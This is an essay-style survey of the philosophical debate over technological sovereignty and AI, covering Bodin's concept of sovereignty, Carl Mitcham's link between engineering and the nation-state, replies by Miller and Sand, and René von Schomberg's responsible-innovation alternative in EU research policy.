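# Technological sovereignty and global cooperation in AI: can states claim innovation as a political good?

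## What would it mean for a state to be sovereign over technology?

Technological sovereignty means a state's authority over technology or, in much policy writing, its ability to obtain, develop and use the technologies it needs. Governments invoke it when they subsidise chip production, restrict where companies may store data, or pay for language models in national languages. Philosophers of technology ask the more basic question of whether a state has any rightful claim over technological innovation, or whether innovation should stay open to everyone.

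In 2022 the American philosopher Carl Mitcham gave a lecture that tied modern engineering to the rise of the nation-state. René von Schomberg, a former European Commission official, answered the case for state control in *On Technological and Innovation Sovereignty* (2025). Von Schomberg helped create responsible innovation, a largely European approach that steers research toward socially desirable ends through foresight and public participation. They had argued before, when Mitcham's *When Science Becomes Engineering* (2024) commented on an earlier paper by von Schomberg about the norms of science. The Russian philosophers Mikhailovsky and Seredkina then defended a version of Mitcham's idea in *Political Philosophy of Technology and Responsible Innovation in a Multipolar World* (2025), using Russian and Chinese AI ethics as their cases. Meanwhile, innovation-policy researchers, including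 Jakob Edler, have developed technological sovereignty as a guide for research and industrial policy.

Sand (2026), in *Where to Political Philosophy of Technology?*, examines why this is a political question and not only one about how engineers and companies ought to behave. He starts from reasonable disagreement, meaning disagreement about values that persists among people who reason carefully and in good faith. Some of these disagreements are urgent, and everyone does worse if no one decides. So even if every AI developer were scrupulous, people would still have to settle who may decide and by what right. Sand rejects the proposal that politics begins where the acts of many people add up, as when each fisherman on a lake takes a little too much, because the major ethical theories already take account of what others do. He also thinks Mitcham moves too fast in arguing, following Aristotle,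 that political power must step in because moral argument has little influence on behaviour. Mitcham thereby settles what kind of institution is justified before anyone has shown that a separate political philosophy is needed.

### Supreme authority within a territory

The French jurist Jean Bodin gave sovereignty its first extended treatment in 1576, while Calvinist Huguenots and a Catholic monarchy were fighting a civil war. In the chapter *On sovereignty* (Book I, chapter 8; online edition 2012), he called it "the absolute and perpetual power of a commonwealth". Furniss, in *Jean Bodin and the concept of the 'liberal state'*, identifies its working test as the power to give laws to all subjects, collectively and individually. Bodin defined a commonwealth as the properly ordered government, by a sovereign power, of many households and whatever they share. His definition does not list what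 households share, and much of the modern dispute is about whether it includes new technology.

Bodin's sovereign was not subject to human law, but natural and divine law still bound him, and Bodin also expected him to respect property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* finds it unclear how that restraint fits with supreme authority. The difficulty matters for technology because private firms now own most of it. A ruler can have final authority over what inventors may do without owning their inventions.

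The encyclopedia defines sovereignty as supreme authority within a territory. Authority is a right to command and be obeyed, which is more than the power to make people comply. Supremacy puts its holder above every other authority in the same area, as the United States Constitution stands above the government of Pennsylvania. People fall under a state's authority because they live in its territory, whatever their language or religion. On this definition, a large technology company is not sovereign, however many people depend on it. Görnemann (2024) reports in *Digital Sovereignty* that writers often call the big platforms "quasi-sovereign". The qualifier is apt because the platforms set terms for millions of users and for whole markets but are still subject to the law of some state.

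Many scholars now consider it a myth that the system of sovereign states began with the Peace of Westphalia, the conventional starting point, which ended the Thirty Years War in 1648, because important elements of statehood came earlier and states remained subject to limits from above long afterwards. The modern rule is in the United Nations Charter, which prohibits attacks on a state's territorial integrity and political independence and sharply restricts intervention in its affairs. Sovereignty therefore includes both a state's right to govern internally and a bar on interference by others.

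A state's authority can be supreme without covering everything. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* points out that many members of the European Union are sovereign over defence but govern their currencies and trade jointly under EU law. A sovereign state may therefore have supreme authority over all technology, some of it, or none.

### Technology and innovation

In this debate, technology means devices and the know-how needed to make and run them, while innovation means bringing new things into use. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina write that current scholarship takes innovation to include technical development and the commercialisation that follows, a pairing they trace to modern economic theory. For example, a language model's learned parameters and the skill of the engineers who trained it are technology. Innovation happens when a company turns the model into a product and offices, schools and hospitals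 start using it.

A state can inspect, license or ban a device that already exists, but innovation offers no single object to inspect, so a government that wants to influence it has to act earlier and less directly, through research funding, public purchasing, patents and competition law. Von Schomberg therefore treats innovation sovereignty as a concept alongside technological sovereignty, and it means the ability of a political community to decide for itself which innovations people create and spread, and to what ends. Because innovation today reaches people mostly through markets, a political community that claims this ability challenges investors and customers at home as well as foreign powers.

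### From French computers to sovereign AI

The worry behind the phrase goes back to French policy writing of the 1960s. Pierre Cognard, of France's General Delegation for Scientific and Technical Research, thought it absurd to oppose every foreign firm that brought in superior technology, but he did not see how a nation could stay politically independent if such firms came in everywhere. The encyclopedia article *Technological sovereignty* dates the remark to 1964, although the French text in its references appeared in *Le Monde diplomatique* in February 1967. The quoted passage mentions independence but not sovereignty, so it is better evidence for the age of the idea than of the phrase.

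De Gaulle's government acted on the same worry in 1966 with Plan Calcul, France's first information technology programme. According to the archival history *Plan Calcul* (2022), the government wanted to build an industry without creating an arsenal system, the arrangement familiar from weapons production in which the state funds, organises and buys the output. It ended up as funder, entrepreneur and client anyway. One programme proves little about others, but this one suggests that the ability to obtain a technology can be hard to separate from state control over it.

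Görnemann describes how engineers and journalists in the 1990s used the term "cyberspace sovereignty" to mean that the internet lay beyond the reach of territorial law. The internet pioneer John Perry Barlow issued a declaration of its independence in 1996. This vision faded as commercial online services multiplied and governments increasingly applied national law to them. In a 2010 white paper, the Chinese government claimed sovereignty over the internet within China's borders. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) counts this claim among the origins of today's digital sovereignty.

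Several later shocks brought the idea into Western policy. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 about surveillance by the United States National Security Agency led to proposals for protecting the data of people outside the United States. During the pandemic, factories closed and governments restricted exports of goods that other countries needed. March and Schieferdecker, who treat technological sovereignty as a matter of ability, list shortages of masks and vaccines among the causes of the idea's revival, along with the dispute over the Chinese company Huawei's role in building 5G networks. DLR Projektträger's *Strategically Securing Technological Sovereignty* (2025), a German discussion paper, adds the semiconductor crisis and contrasts the new concern for resilience with the long period when efficiency through the international division of labour came first.

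AI is the third. Governments from Brazil to India are building national computing infrastructure or language models, and companies now sell them "sovereign" clouds, models and data centres. Yew and colleagues warn that these companies may come to define sovereignty on their own terms. In 2026 the European Commission presented a Technological Sovereignty Package, which covers chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software, according to Verhulst and Otero's *The Triad of Tech Sovereignty*.

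These episodes raised different problems, and a state could solve either one and still have the other. The Snowden disclosures concerned a foreign agency reading data that other countries' laws should have protected. During the pandemic, the problem was that goods failed to arrive.

### Regulating, obtaining and withholding

The term "technological sovereignty" therefore covers at least three claims. A state may claim authority to regulate technology on its territory. It may claim, or aspire to, the ability to obtain and develop technology. Or it may claim a right to withhold technology from others. This division is a tool for reading the debate, in which participants often move from one claim to another without saying so.

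The most common shift in meaning is from authority to ability. An article in Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional law, criticizes the Berlin Declaration, a European statement on digital sovereignty, for concentrating on building technological capacity and reducing critical dependencies. It argues that this leaves out the legal core of sovereignty, the ultimate authority to impose and enforce law, and that Europe cannot act autonomously unless it enforces its law against large technology companies. The article is right about what sovereignty means. A country that makes its own chips but cannot force a company to obey a court has technological capacity but lacks the more basic power to enforce its law.

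A case from South Korea shows that a state can regulate an AI model developed elsewhere. The Chinese company DeepSeek offered its model to users in Korea, and Korea's data protection authority investigated the company for sending their data abroad without the required safeguards. Yew and colleagues cite the case as an example of a state's capacity to regulate what crosses its borders. Korea could act because the users were in Korea.

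The investigation did not, however, improve Korea's ability to train such a model, which takes computing power, data and engineers. Korea has pursued that ability separately, partly out of national pride. When OpenAI's GPT-4 described the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between Korea and Japan, contrary to the Korean government's position, the answer spurred Korean efforts to build language models at home. A Korean regulator could conceivably have ordered OpenAI to change the answer, but that order would not have given Korea a model of its own.

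Korea also could not withhold DeepSeek's model from anyone, since only China has jurisdiction over the company. Even China's control is limited, because DeepSeek has released models with open weights. Their learned parameters are public, so anyone with enough computing power can run and alter them. An export ban would come too late for the copies already downloaded. A Korean company can run such a copy without depending on DeepSeek's servers, though it may still be unable to train the next model.

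A plainer case of withholding came in 2019, when the US Department of Commerce forced Google to stop doing business with Huawei. China had full legal authority over Huawei, but this did not help it replace what Google had supplied. Görnemann cites the episode as an example of the political leverage created by one-sided dependence, in which a country or company relies on a supplier that has no ready substitute and can cut off access with little harm to itself. The order bound Google because Google is an American company, so it was formally ordinary domestic regulation, although most of its effect was abroad.

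All this matters most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Better models soon overtake any frontier model, so a state has to keep renewing its access. Few states can do that alone. France has sought partners in India and the United Arab Emirates for a "third pole" beside the United States and China, and Singapore and Rwanda have led the writing of an AI guide that advises small states to pool demand and talent. Such countries have the authority to regulate AI at home on their own, but their ability to obtain it depends on cooperation.

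### Three ways in which innovation could be a political good

None of these claims explains why a state should be entitled to what it claims. That entitlement requires innovation to be in some sense a political good, meaning something a political community may rightly pursue, protect or direct through collective decisions. (Economists use "public good" differently, for something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that no one can be prevented from using.) Writers in the debate rely on three different senses of the idea, though they do not sort them this way.

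On the most modest view, technology is a means to tasks that a state legitimately has anyway, such as defence, public health or keeping the electricity on. Edler comes closest to this view. In his chapter of a European Commission report (2024), he writes that governments have always had a duty to ensure that core technologies are available, and with colleagues he defines technological sovereignty as a state's capacity to get critical technologies without one-sided dependence. This justifies only what the task requires. If several reliable foreign suppliers can provide a vaccine, the duty to protect public health gives the state no reason to insist on making it at home. Görnemann similarly argues that complete self-sufficiency in digital technology is neither possible nor sensible, and that a real choice between alternatives may be enough.

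Von Schomberg comes closest to a more ambitious view, that the direction of innovation should be open to collective decision. In the abstract of his article, he writes of embedding social and political objectives in the development of technology. He complains, in a passage that Mikhailovsky and Seredkina quote, that the EU's AI Act secures compliance with ethical standards yet "falls short of defining socially desirable outcomes". A community that accepted this view could ask what AI is for without waiting for a product to cause harm. But the view does not require that the community be a state, or that the state control the technology. Von Schomberg objects to Mitcham's version of technological sovereignty because he expects it to lead away from an open economy. His critics reply that political aims for technology need not be nationalist. Sand's point about reasonable disagreement applies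 to both sides, since people who agree that innovation needs a direction may still disagree in good faith about which direction to choose.

Mitcham's lecture fits the third sense, in which technology is part of what makes a state a state. He argues that the nation-state and modern engineering arose together and strengthened each other. If so, a state making decisions about technology is deciding about part of itself, much as it does with its army or its courts. This is the strongest of the three senses and the one that most needs further argument, because a history of how states came to depend on engineering does not establish what they are entitled to do with it.

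## Why does Carl Mitcham tie modern technology to the sovereign state?

Mitcham gave his 2022 lecture in memory of Bernard Stiegler, a French philosopher of technology, but based it on the work of Leo Strauss, a German-American political philosopher who thought modern politics had abandoned the ancient concern with virtue. If political and technological sovereignty emerged together, as Mitcham supposes, then railways and power grids are part of what a nation-state is, not just tools its government uses.

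Mitcham uses "technological sovereignty" to mean the dominating power of engineering itself over nature and, increasingly, over the way people live. Policy writers use the term for something that a state has.

### From city walls to surveyed borders

Mitcham describes his lecture as episodic and somewhat circular. Put in order, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Ancient cities did not need sovereignty in the modern sense. Citizens lived inside walls and could see and address one another directly, so they shared power and competed for it without any apparatus to connect them. Aristotle accordingly described the city by the good life it made possible, and Bodin later criticised him for it, because a definition in terms of power covers more kinds of community.

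2. Empires did without it too. An emperor ruled from far away, through officials and allies who competed for access to him, and peasant families kept some autonomy. Imperial borders were vague, and both Roman and Han Chinese emperors found that walls could not secure them.

3. The nation-state is larger than a city and smaller than an empire, and it claims full authority up to a definite line. To make that claim good, a government has to survey and police its border, keep track of its population, and build transport and communications so that its orders keep their force at a distance. Mitcham compares the loss it has to overcome with the inverse square law in physics, by which light fades with the square of the distance from its source. The state also comes to depend on mass industrial production, which he considers the most consequential technology of all.

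4. Religion supplied the model of an absolute ruler. Judaism, Christianity and Islam each teach that one God has unlimited power, and kings aspired to a smaller version of it. Mitcham borrows here from the French political philosopher Pierre Manent, who argues that the Church could live with a Christian king more easily than with a city, whose citizens forgot their souls in civic quarrels, or with an emperor, who claimed universal authority in rivalry with the pope. When the Reformation brought religious war, Bodin and others looked for an authority strong enough to end it.

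5. Machiavelli and Francis Bacon changed what politics was for. Machiavelli judged rulers by their power to master events, where earlier philosophers had asked whether a political order made people virtuous. Bacon, an English statesman and philosopher, extended this mastery to nature and wanted knowledge to relieve human want. The Institution of Civil Engineers wrote the same aim into its charter of 1828, which defined engineering as the art of putting nature's sources of power to human use.

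6. Engineering then kept the liberal state stable. John Locke had defended a right to private property, and industry made the resulting inequality bearable, because the poor gained a little even while the rich gained more. Mitcham concludes: "No nation-state without technology; no modern technology without the nation-state."

The third step has the best support. A government cannot tax or protect people up to a border until someone has mapped it, and its orders have little effect in a province that they take weeks to reach. The dates fit less well, because Bodin published his theory in 1576 and British engineers founded their institution in 1818. European rulers therefore claimed sovereignty for some two centuries before they had modern factories. Mitcham could answer that they already had surveyors and roads, but ancient Rome had both too, so neither is distinctively modern.

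Mitcham gives less argument for the reverse claim, that modern technology needs the nation-state. Rulers did encourage technology. Charles II chartered the Royal Society soon after two decades of civil conflict in England, and one can read the society as a response to the religious fanaticism behind that conflict. But although the charter is evidence that the king welcomed the new science, it doesn't show that the science would have failed without him.

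The religious step in Mitcham's argument is the most doubtful. He holds that the idea of extreme sovereignty is absent from the Daoist, Confucian and Buddhist traditions, whose teachings rest more on practice than on revealed doctrine. Yet China now makes some of the broadest sovereignty claims of any state, including over the internet within its borders. One could reply that China adopted a form of state developed in Europe. But in that case a government can adopt sovereignty without the theology, and the theology explains where the idea began but not why states keep it.

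### The "Tractatus Politico-Technologicus"

In 1670 the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza published his *Tractatus Theologico-Politicus*, a treatise on theology and politics that used criticism of the Bible to weaken religious fanaticism. Mitcham thinks it should have a companion in which technology takes the place of theology. He sketches three parts for this "Tractatus Politico-Technologicus" but does not write it.

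The opening part would extend Spinoza's defence of liberalism. Spinoza agreed with Thomas Hobbes that the state exists to provide peace and security, but he wanted to achieve them through democratic government and freedom of thought, which also lets science grow. Mitcham would show that modern science, once free, leads to free engineering. He calls this "laissez-innover", after laissez-faire, meaning that people should be left to innovate as they like.

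He would next examine how free-market capitalism captures that liberty. Engineers who are free to build anything end up building what sells, and the result is a "juggernaut" that reshapes everyday life without anyone having chosen it. His lecture cites the example of internet platforms, whose users produce the content without pay or complaint.

The last part would describe how the juggernaut turns against its supposed purpose. Fascist and communist states combined sovereignty with technology to attack their own populations. Pollution and climate damage threaten every political order, since all depend on the natural environment. This is the most forceful part of the plan because it judges the modern state by its own standard. If peace and security justify sovereignty, a state whose technology undermines them weakens its claim to obedience.

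Mitcham would then study attempts to restrain such destructive sovereignties, above all international human rights institutions and global environmental regulation. He is not hopeful about these attempts, citing Machiavelli's observation that armed prophets fare better than unarmed ones and Stalin's question about how many divisions the pope had. Like the pope, an international body that can only appeal to conscience has no army to enforce its demands.

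### Why a shared history does not confer a right

Mitcham admits that he has played "a little fast and loose" with the word sovereignty. Bodin's sovereign gives laws and claims obedience, whereas a dam or a railway changes how people live without issuing commands. The comparison between the state and technology holds if sovereignty means dominant power, but then it concerns only who or what has power. It fails if sovereignty means rightful authority, which a state may have but engineering does not. Neither reading implies that the state has a right to direct technology.

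Mitcham's history does not establish that right either. Newspapers also helped to make nations, by giving people who would never meet the same events to talk about, yet few would conclude that a government may decide what newspapers print. Getting from the history to a right requires a further principle. One possible principle, that a state may control whatever its existence depends on, would allow far too much, since states also depend on farming and on people having children.

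A better candidate is the principle that people should have a say over the powers that govern their lives. This fits Mitcham's view that engineering governs people without their consent, and it would justify parliaments and regulators in scrutinizing new technology before it causes harm. But the principle gives a say to whoever has to live with the technology, and those people may be spread over many states or be a minority that their own government ignores.

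Mitcham himself does not argue that states have this entitlement. He names no technology that a state should own, license or keep from others. He comes closest when he quotes Strauss on the ancient philosophers, who wanted a wise city to supervise inventions but had to make an exception for weapons. Most of what he says about the present is a warning about autonomous weapons in the hands of authoritarian governments, the gap between rich and poor, and "increasing alliances between engineering and nationalist capitalisms".

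That last phrase nearly describes the industrial policy that many governments now pursue in the name of technological sovereignty. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina nevertheless cite the lecture to support their defence of national models of AI development. They paraphrase Mitcham as saying that technological sovereignty emerged together with nation-states that aim to promote specific technologies. Mitcham himself says that states came to depend on engineering, a view compatible with thinking that they promote too much of it. Von Schomberg also responds to him as an advocate of state control, a reading for which the lecture gives limited support.

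### Aristotle and the limits of moral argument

Mitcham's second argument, which does not depend on the history of the state, appears briefly in the abstract for a workshop at c:o/re, a research centre in Aachen, *Political Philosophy of Engineering and Technology* (2024). He asks why the philosophy and ethics of technology are not adequate, and takes his answer from the last chapter of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle turns from ethics to politics. Aristotle writes that moral arguments can encourage people who already have a noble character but are not enough to make most people good.

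Mitcham argues that engineered systems now threaten the world people live in, through their successes as well as through destruction. Averting this requires very many people to behave differently. Moral argument will persuade only some of them, so political action is needed to change how the rest behave. He thinks only a culture "blinded by excessive individualism" could suppose otherwise.

Mitcham (2023), in *Plea for the Political Philosophy of Engineering and Technology*, had already argued that since the 1970s his discipline, the philosophy of technology, had neglected political questions in favour of ethics, knowledge and the nature of technology. The ethics it produced, he thought, failed to deal with two problems. One is the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that no one is clearly responsible for it. The other is "cultural lag", in which technological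 power grows faster than regulation and political control. The neglect has eased since then. Schmidt (2026), in *Hybrid workshop June 15*, announced a meeting of a special interest group on the political philosophy of technology and engineering, which the Society for Philosophy and Technology sponsors.

The workshop abstract also cites a passage near the beginning of the *Ethics*, where Aristotle says that politics determines how a city pursues its arts and sciences. Because this passage is about who may decide, it bears more directly on whether a state may claim authority over innovation than the later passage, which is about what motivates people. Aristotle gives politics this role because it aims at the human good as a whole, which generalship and household management serve only in part.

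But by Mitcham's own account, the modern theory of the state began when Bodin defined political community by power instead of human flourishing. A state defined by power cannot simply claim the authority that Aristotle gave to the city. Its government would have to show that it directs technology toward a good that citizens share, and citizens of a large modern society disagree about what that good is.

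### Liberalism in AI ethics

Mitcham has since applied the charge of individualism to AI. In a 2024 interview with Mikhailovsky and Seredkina, he said that ethics alone could not meet the challenges of AI and that politics had to complement it if people were to flourish. They also summarise his 2024 chapter "Artificial Intelligence Liberalism", where he argues that AI creates political pressures that existing social and political theory cannot handle.

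Mitcham uses "liberalism" to mean the theory that starts from the freedom of equal individuals. He thinks the AI community is so closely tied to liberalism that it discusses even the common good in terms of individual autonomy. He also sees a paradox in liberals promoting one cosmopolitan order in the name of freedom, because this makes life difficult for people who want to be modern in a different way from the capitalist West.

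The description is too sweeping as an account of Western AI ethics. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina themselves discuss the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, whose democratic view centres on the common good rather than the isolated individual. He expects citizens to work out what the common good is through public deliberation. The paradox is a stronger argument, since a company that trains one model for the whole world does bring some people's assumptions into other people's lives. But it does not favour the state in particular, because a national government that orders a single "sovereign" model for all its citizens can do the same to a religious or linguistic minority.

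Mitcham also objects that Western regimes, in the name of equality, resist recognising any politically important difference between the many and the few. His argument from Aristotle depends on such a difference, because it separates people who can be moved by moral reasons from people who cannot. Applying the argument to AI policy raises the problem of identifying the few. Engineers understand the systems best, but technical knowledge does not guarantee good character, and officials are no more likely to have good character than engineers are.

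### Publics without a common territory

In one of several replies to Mitcham's lecture printed in the same journal, the philosopher Glen Miller accepts the need for a political philosophy of technology but doubts that sovereignty can remain as it was. He observes that thinkers have understood sovereignty as an agreement among households, as ultimate authority, or as the expression of a general will. Even as these conceptions changed, sovereignty nearly always arose among people who lived in the same area, shared at least some concerns, and used roughly the same technology.

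Miller thinks recent technologies have weakened this condition by loosening ties between neighbours and creating networks across distance and culture. He draws on John Dewey, the American philosopher who held that a "public" forms when people face a common problem. Someone worried about online disinformation, for example, may now have more in common with people on another continent than with the family next door. Miller infers that the state's ultimate authority has weakened and that its legitimacy depends more than ever on using it rarely and prudently. He argues that decisions should be as decentralised as possible and may have to take forms that do not follow geography.

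This is a good objection to treating the territorial state as the natural owner of technological decisions. However, a public does not yet have authority. The users of a chatbot may form a public in Dewey's sense, but they have no court that can order the company to hand over records, whereas the Korean regulator that investigated DeepSeek had legal powers. Miller concedes that geopolitical realities seem to require some form of ultimate authority, but he does not explain how a non-territorial body would enforce its decisions against a government that refused to comply.

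Miller also presses Mitcham on what people hope for from technology. The American Apollo programme was a feat of engineering that also signalled future military strength to rivals and gave Americans a story about themselves. He says that political philosophy has to account for such shared ambitions along with safety and convenience. These ambitions give a state a more attractive reason to support innovation than the fear of dependence, but they also make it harder to keep national prestige out of decisions about which technologies people need.

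Another reply, *For Dialogue Between Strauss and Stiegler* (2022), goes further in Miller's direction. It starts from the Greek terms *polis* and *nomos*, the political community and its law, and argues that technology has transformed both, so we must ask what new geopolitical arrangement is possible in a digital age when humans are damaging the planet. If that is right, Mitcham's history ends too early, because the same kind of engineering that helped build the nation-state may now be changing it into something else.

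Diduch, by contrast, defends Mitcham's use of Strauss. He holds that a political philosophy of technology follows from the core of Strauss's analysis of modernity, and he singles out an image that Mitcham borrowed from Strauss. In Plato's allegory, people live in a cave and mistake shadows for reality until someone climbs out into the sunlight. Strauss imagined modern people digging a pit beneath that cave. To get out, they would first have to climb back up to the cave, using artificial tools that Plato's prisoners never needed, and they would be foolish to take those tools for a sign of progress.

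For Diduch, the image captures how artificial modern life has become and how much of it began with deliberate intervention. He thinks it allows followers of Strauss to ally with contemporary philosophers of technology. His reading helps defend Mitcham's diagnosis of modernity by explaining why more invention may leave people no wiser about what they want from it. But it does not establish who should address the problem, so the gap between history and entitlement remains.

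### Disagreement that cannot wait

Sand concentrates on the argument from Aristotle. He says it equivocates by treating a case for using political power as a case for a branch of philosophy. He compares it with the familiar reading of Hobbes, in which selfish people need a ruler to save them from chaos. That argument may be sound, but someone who takes up political philosophy without assuming it might end up an anarchist, a liberal or a socialist.

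Force is not always a good answer either, because people disregard moral arguments for different reasons. Some cannot comply, or would have to give up too much, such as a person who could rescue someone from drowning only by sacrificing a loved one's life. Others accept the moral principle but reject a fact, like a man who agrees that we have duties to future people but thinks climate change is a fiction. Sand is sure that the man is wrong, but coercing him would still override his judgement on the assumption that one's own cannot be mistaken. Others have good reasons for disagreeing. Sand adds that politicians are people too, so if moral reasons do not move most of us, handing the problem to politics does not solve it.

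None of this rules out coercion. Governments stop drunk drivers who sincerely believe they drive well, and Sand doubts that gentle incentives would be enough. He argues that a government needs a better justification for force than the conviction that the other side is wrong.

Mitcham starts from the philosopher Charles Larmore, who distinguishes a reason to do something from a reason to demand it of others. Excellent reasons for me to eat less meat don't by themselves entitle me to require that you eat less, much less entitle the police to make you. Larmore thinks political philosophy is concerned with this difference. It has to work out "how our common life should be authoritatively structured" when even the most reasonable people disagree about morality.

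The political philosopher John Rawls drew a stricter conclusion from the same fact. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Rawls held that because reasonable people disagree so widely about ethical truth, beliefs about it may not serve as premises in political reasoning. In a passage that Sand quotes, Larmore says that political philosophy must still rely on some moral principles that are valid beforehand, since without them no one could say how to set up rules with authority over everyone. The difference affects how a government may justify restricting a technology. Rawls's view would bar it from appealing to a contested doctrine about human nature, while Larmore's would let it appeal to morality as long as it also explained why people who reasonably disagree should obey.

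Private disagreements can be just as reasonable as political ones, but they usually need no political theory because they don't meet Sand's condition of urgency. Sand and his wife differ about their son's education, but they know the enrolment deadline months ahead and can change schools if the first one disappoints. Climate change, state surveillance, germline editing (altering genes that children will inherit) and superintelligent technology do not offer the same time or chance to change course. If people put off a decision until everyone agrees, it will probably come too late. Sand compares this to a couple who argue over two films until both have started. The couple could toss a coin, but societies with millions of members and far higher stakes need a procedure that the losers can accept.

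Urgency is a reasonable addition, but people also disagree in good faith about what is urgent, and Sand does not resolve this difficulty. Some think superintelligent AI is close and others think it is remote, and a government that acts on either belief has already taken a side. A fair procedure would therefore have to cover both the decision to treat a matter as urgent and the decision that follows.

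Sand prefers this starting point to that of Maarten Franssen, another philosopher of technology, who assigns individual conduct to ethics and the combined effects of many people's conduct to political philosophy. Franssen's division resembles Mitcham's complaint about many hands. Sand objects that ethics already covers such effects, drawing on the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit showed that theories of self-interest fail in cases like the overfished lake, and he held that a moral theory, unlike a theory of self-interest, has to work for the group as well as for the individual. Kant's ethics does this by asking what one could will everyone to do. Sand therefore argues that Franssen's line separates selfishness from morality, with both ethics and politics on the side of morality.

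Sand is right about the theories, but he gives little attention to a practical problem. Even if all fishermen shared the same values and wanted to take only a fair share, they would still need to know how many fish that is. Someone has to count the stock, set a quota and change it after a bad year. Sand mentions catch limits only as a remedy for when morality fails to restrain people. The need for a common rule is a separate reason for political authority, and it supports part of what Franssen and Mitcham were trying to show.

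Neither reason for authority determines who should hold it. Sand leaves the choice of institutions open and suggests studying technological utopias, which may reveal options that both sides of a dispute have missed. The people who fish a single lake could set its quota. But climate change, or a company's plan to publish the weights of a powerful AI model, can affect people who have no vote where the decision is made. The company's home state has the legal power to stop publication but is not accountable to foreigners. Foreign governments are accountable to their own citizens, at least in democracies, but may learn of the model only after copies are in circulation. An international body could include everyone and still lack the means to enforce its ruling. Which political body should settle an urgent disagreement when most of the people it affects live outside the state that can act?

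## How does René von Schomberg answer the case for state control?

Von Schomberg wants researchers, companies, civic groups and public authorities to resolve such disagreements together, rather than leave them to any single body. They would work out what a technology should achieve while they can still change it, and he wants public money to support the result. He presented this approach as an alternative to state control in a March 2025 journal article responding to Mitcham's lecture, *Political Philosophy of Technology* (2022).

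### Three ways of governing technology

The article's abstract names three "paradigms": nation-state governance of technology, modern market innovation, and responsible innovation. Von Schomberg's earlier chapter, *Why Responsible Innovation* (2019), and a working paper by von Schomberg and Böschen, *Advancing Open, Responsible Research and Innovation* (2025), help to explain how each one works. The working paper also applies the argument about sovereignty to European research policy.

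Under nation-state governance, the government tries to control whether the country has a technology, who makes it and who may obtain it. Von Schomberg and Böschen describe a top-down approach that protects some national or regional autonomy over essential technologies and may leave less to the market. France's Plan Calcul was one example. Such a policy can succeed without governing the technology's purpose. The EU's Chips Act of 2023, for example, aims for Europe to have 20% of the world's chip production capacity. This target covers how much to produce and where, but not what the chips are used for.

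Under market innovation, companies and investors decide what to develop, and customers decide which products survive. Von Schomberg writes that democratic states have limited their responsibility for new technologies to the safety, quality and efficacy of products, which companies must demonstrate before selling them. For medicines, authorities sometimes also ask whether the benefit justifies the cost. But no one asks on society's behalf whether a product was worth developing, or which products are missing because the people who need them cannot pay.

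This approach is technology-neutral, meaning the rules do not favour one technique over another and leave the market to find the best solution. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina count neutrality among the reasons why the ethics of technology has failed to guide development within a national political framework. But neutrality is not solely to blame. A cap on a power company's carbon emissions is neutral between wind, nuclear and anything else that stays under the cap, yet it pushes the whole industry in a direction a legislature chose. The narrowness von Schomberg describes comes from how few things the rules test for.

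Under responsible innovation, the people who develop a technology and the people who will live with it try to control its direction by deciding together. The state mainly brings them together and funds research whose benefits are distant or widely shared, because markets seldom pay for it. But a company that never applies for public money has little reason to take part, and no one has the authority to decide when participants cannot agree.

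### Responsible innovation in European research policy

A common version of responsible innovation, which Richard Owen, Phil Macnaghten and Jack Stilgoe set out in 2012, has four dimensions: anticipation, inclusion, reflexivity and responsiveness. For a team planning an AI system to help hospitals decide which patients to see first, anticipation means thinking ahead about how the system could go wrong or change the work of the ward. Inclusion means involving nurses and patients as well as engineers and managers. Reflexivity means examining the team's own assumptions, such as the belief that shorter queues are what patients most want. Responsiveness, without which the other three would be little more than consultation, means changing the design or dropping the project because of what the team has learned.

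Von Schomberg and Böschen offer Living Labs as a working example. These projects develop and test new products or services in real communities, involving citizens, academics, companies and public authorities. The European network of such labs dates from 2006, and the number of labs that meet its benchmarks has grown to more than 480. That is good evidence that the method can be put into practice, but the number of labs doesn't show how often citizens changed what a company planned to do.

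The EU built responsible innovation into Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020, and in the process turned it into a set of administrative requirements, including public engagement, gender equality, ethics, open access and science education. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina, citing an analysis from 2020, write that the idea had almost completely disappeared from the legal texts of the next programme, Horizon Europe. Von Schomberg and Böschen, however, point out that the programme's regulation still lists responsible research and innovation as an operational objective and asks for citizens to help design research agendas. Both accounts can be largely right, since the idea could have stopped being a theme of the whole programme but survived as one objective among many.

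The Commission's proposal for 2028 to 2034 goes further by dropping the objective, though it would double the budget. It refers instead to research that "facilitates societal acceptance of technologies". Von Schomberg and Böschen object that acceptance is the wrong aim, because responsible innovation is supposed to involve asking whether a technology is acceptable, meaning whether people have good reason to want it. They also warn that campaigns for acceptance more often produce resistance.

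The alternative to state control that von Schomberg recommends depended heavily on one public funder, which now proposes to drop it. This is awkward for his case. Meanwhile, technological sovereignty has become a higher priority. In response, the working paper recommends that the EU pursue technological sovereignty and his alternative together, which would make little sense if the two were simply opposed.

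### Does sovereignty require a closed economy?

Von Schomberg objects that a move toward technological sovereignty would depart from an open economy and a "relatively open innovation ecosystem", a phrase that Mikhailovsky and Seredkina quote and that also appears in the working paper. According to the working paper, sovereignty implies that a state can make the products it needs at home, so it does not rely on world markets for them, which brings some degree of "closedness".

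The reasoning depends on its first step, which many advocates of technological sovereignty would reject. Edler and his colleagues ask only that a state avoid one-sided dependence, and several competing foreign suppliers can achieve that as well as a domestic factory can. Von Schomberg and Böschen accept that a minimal version is possible, in which a state tries only to reduce its unilateral dependencies, concentrates on a few critical technologies, or relies on a network of trustworthy partners. They worry that these limits may not hold, because governments now connect economic security with ever more technologies, from microelectronics to AI, and the pool of reliable partners may shrink. This objection is a prediction about what governments will do in the name of sovereignty rather than a claim about what sovereignty means.

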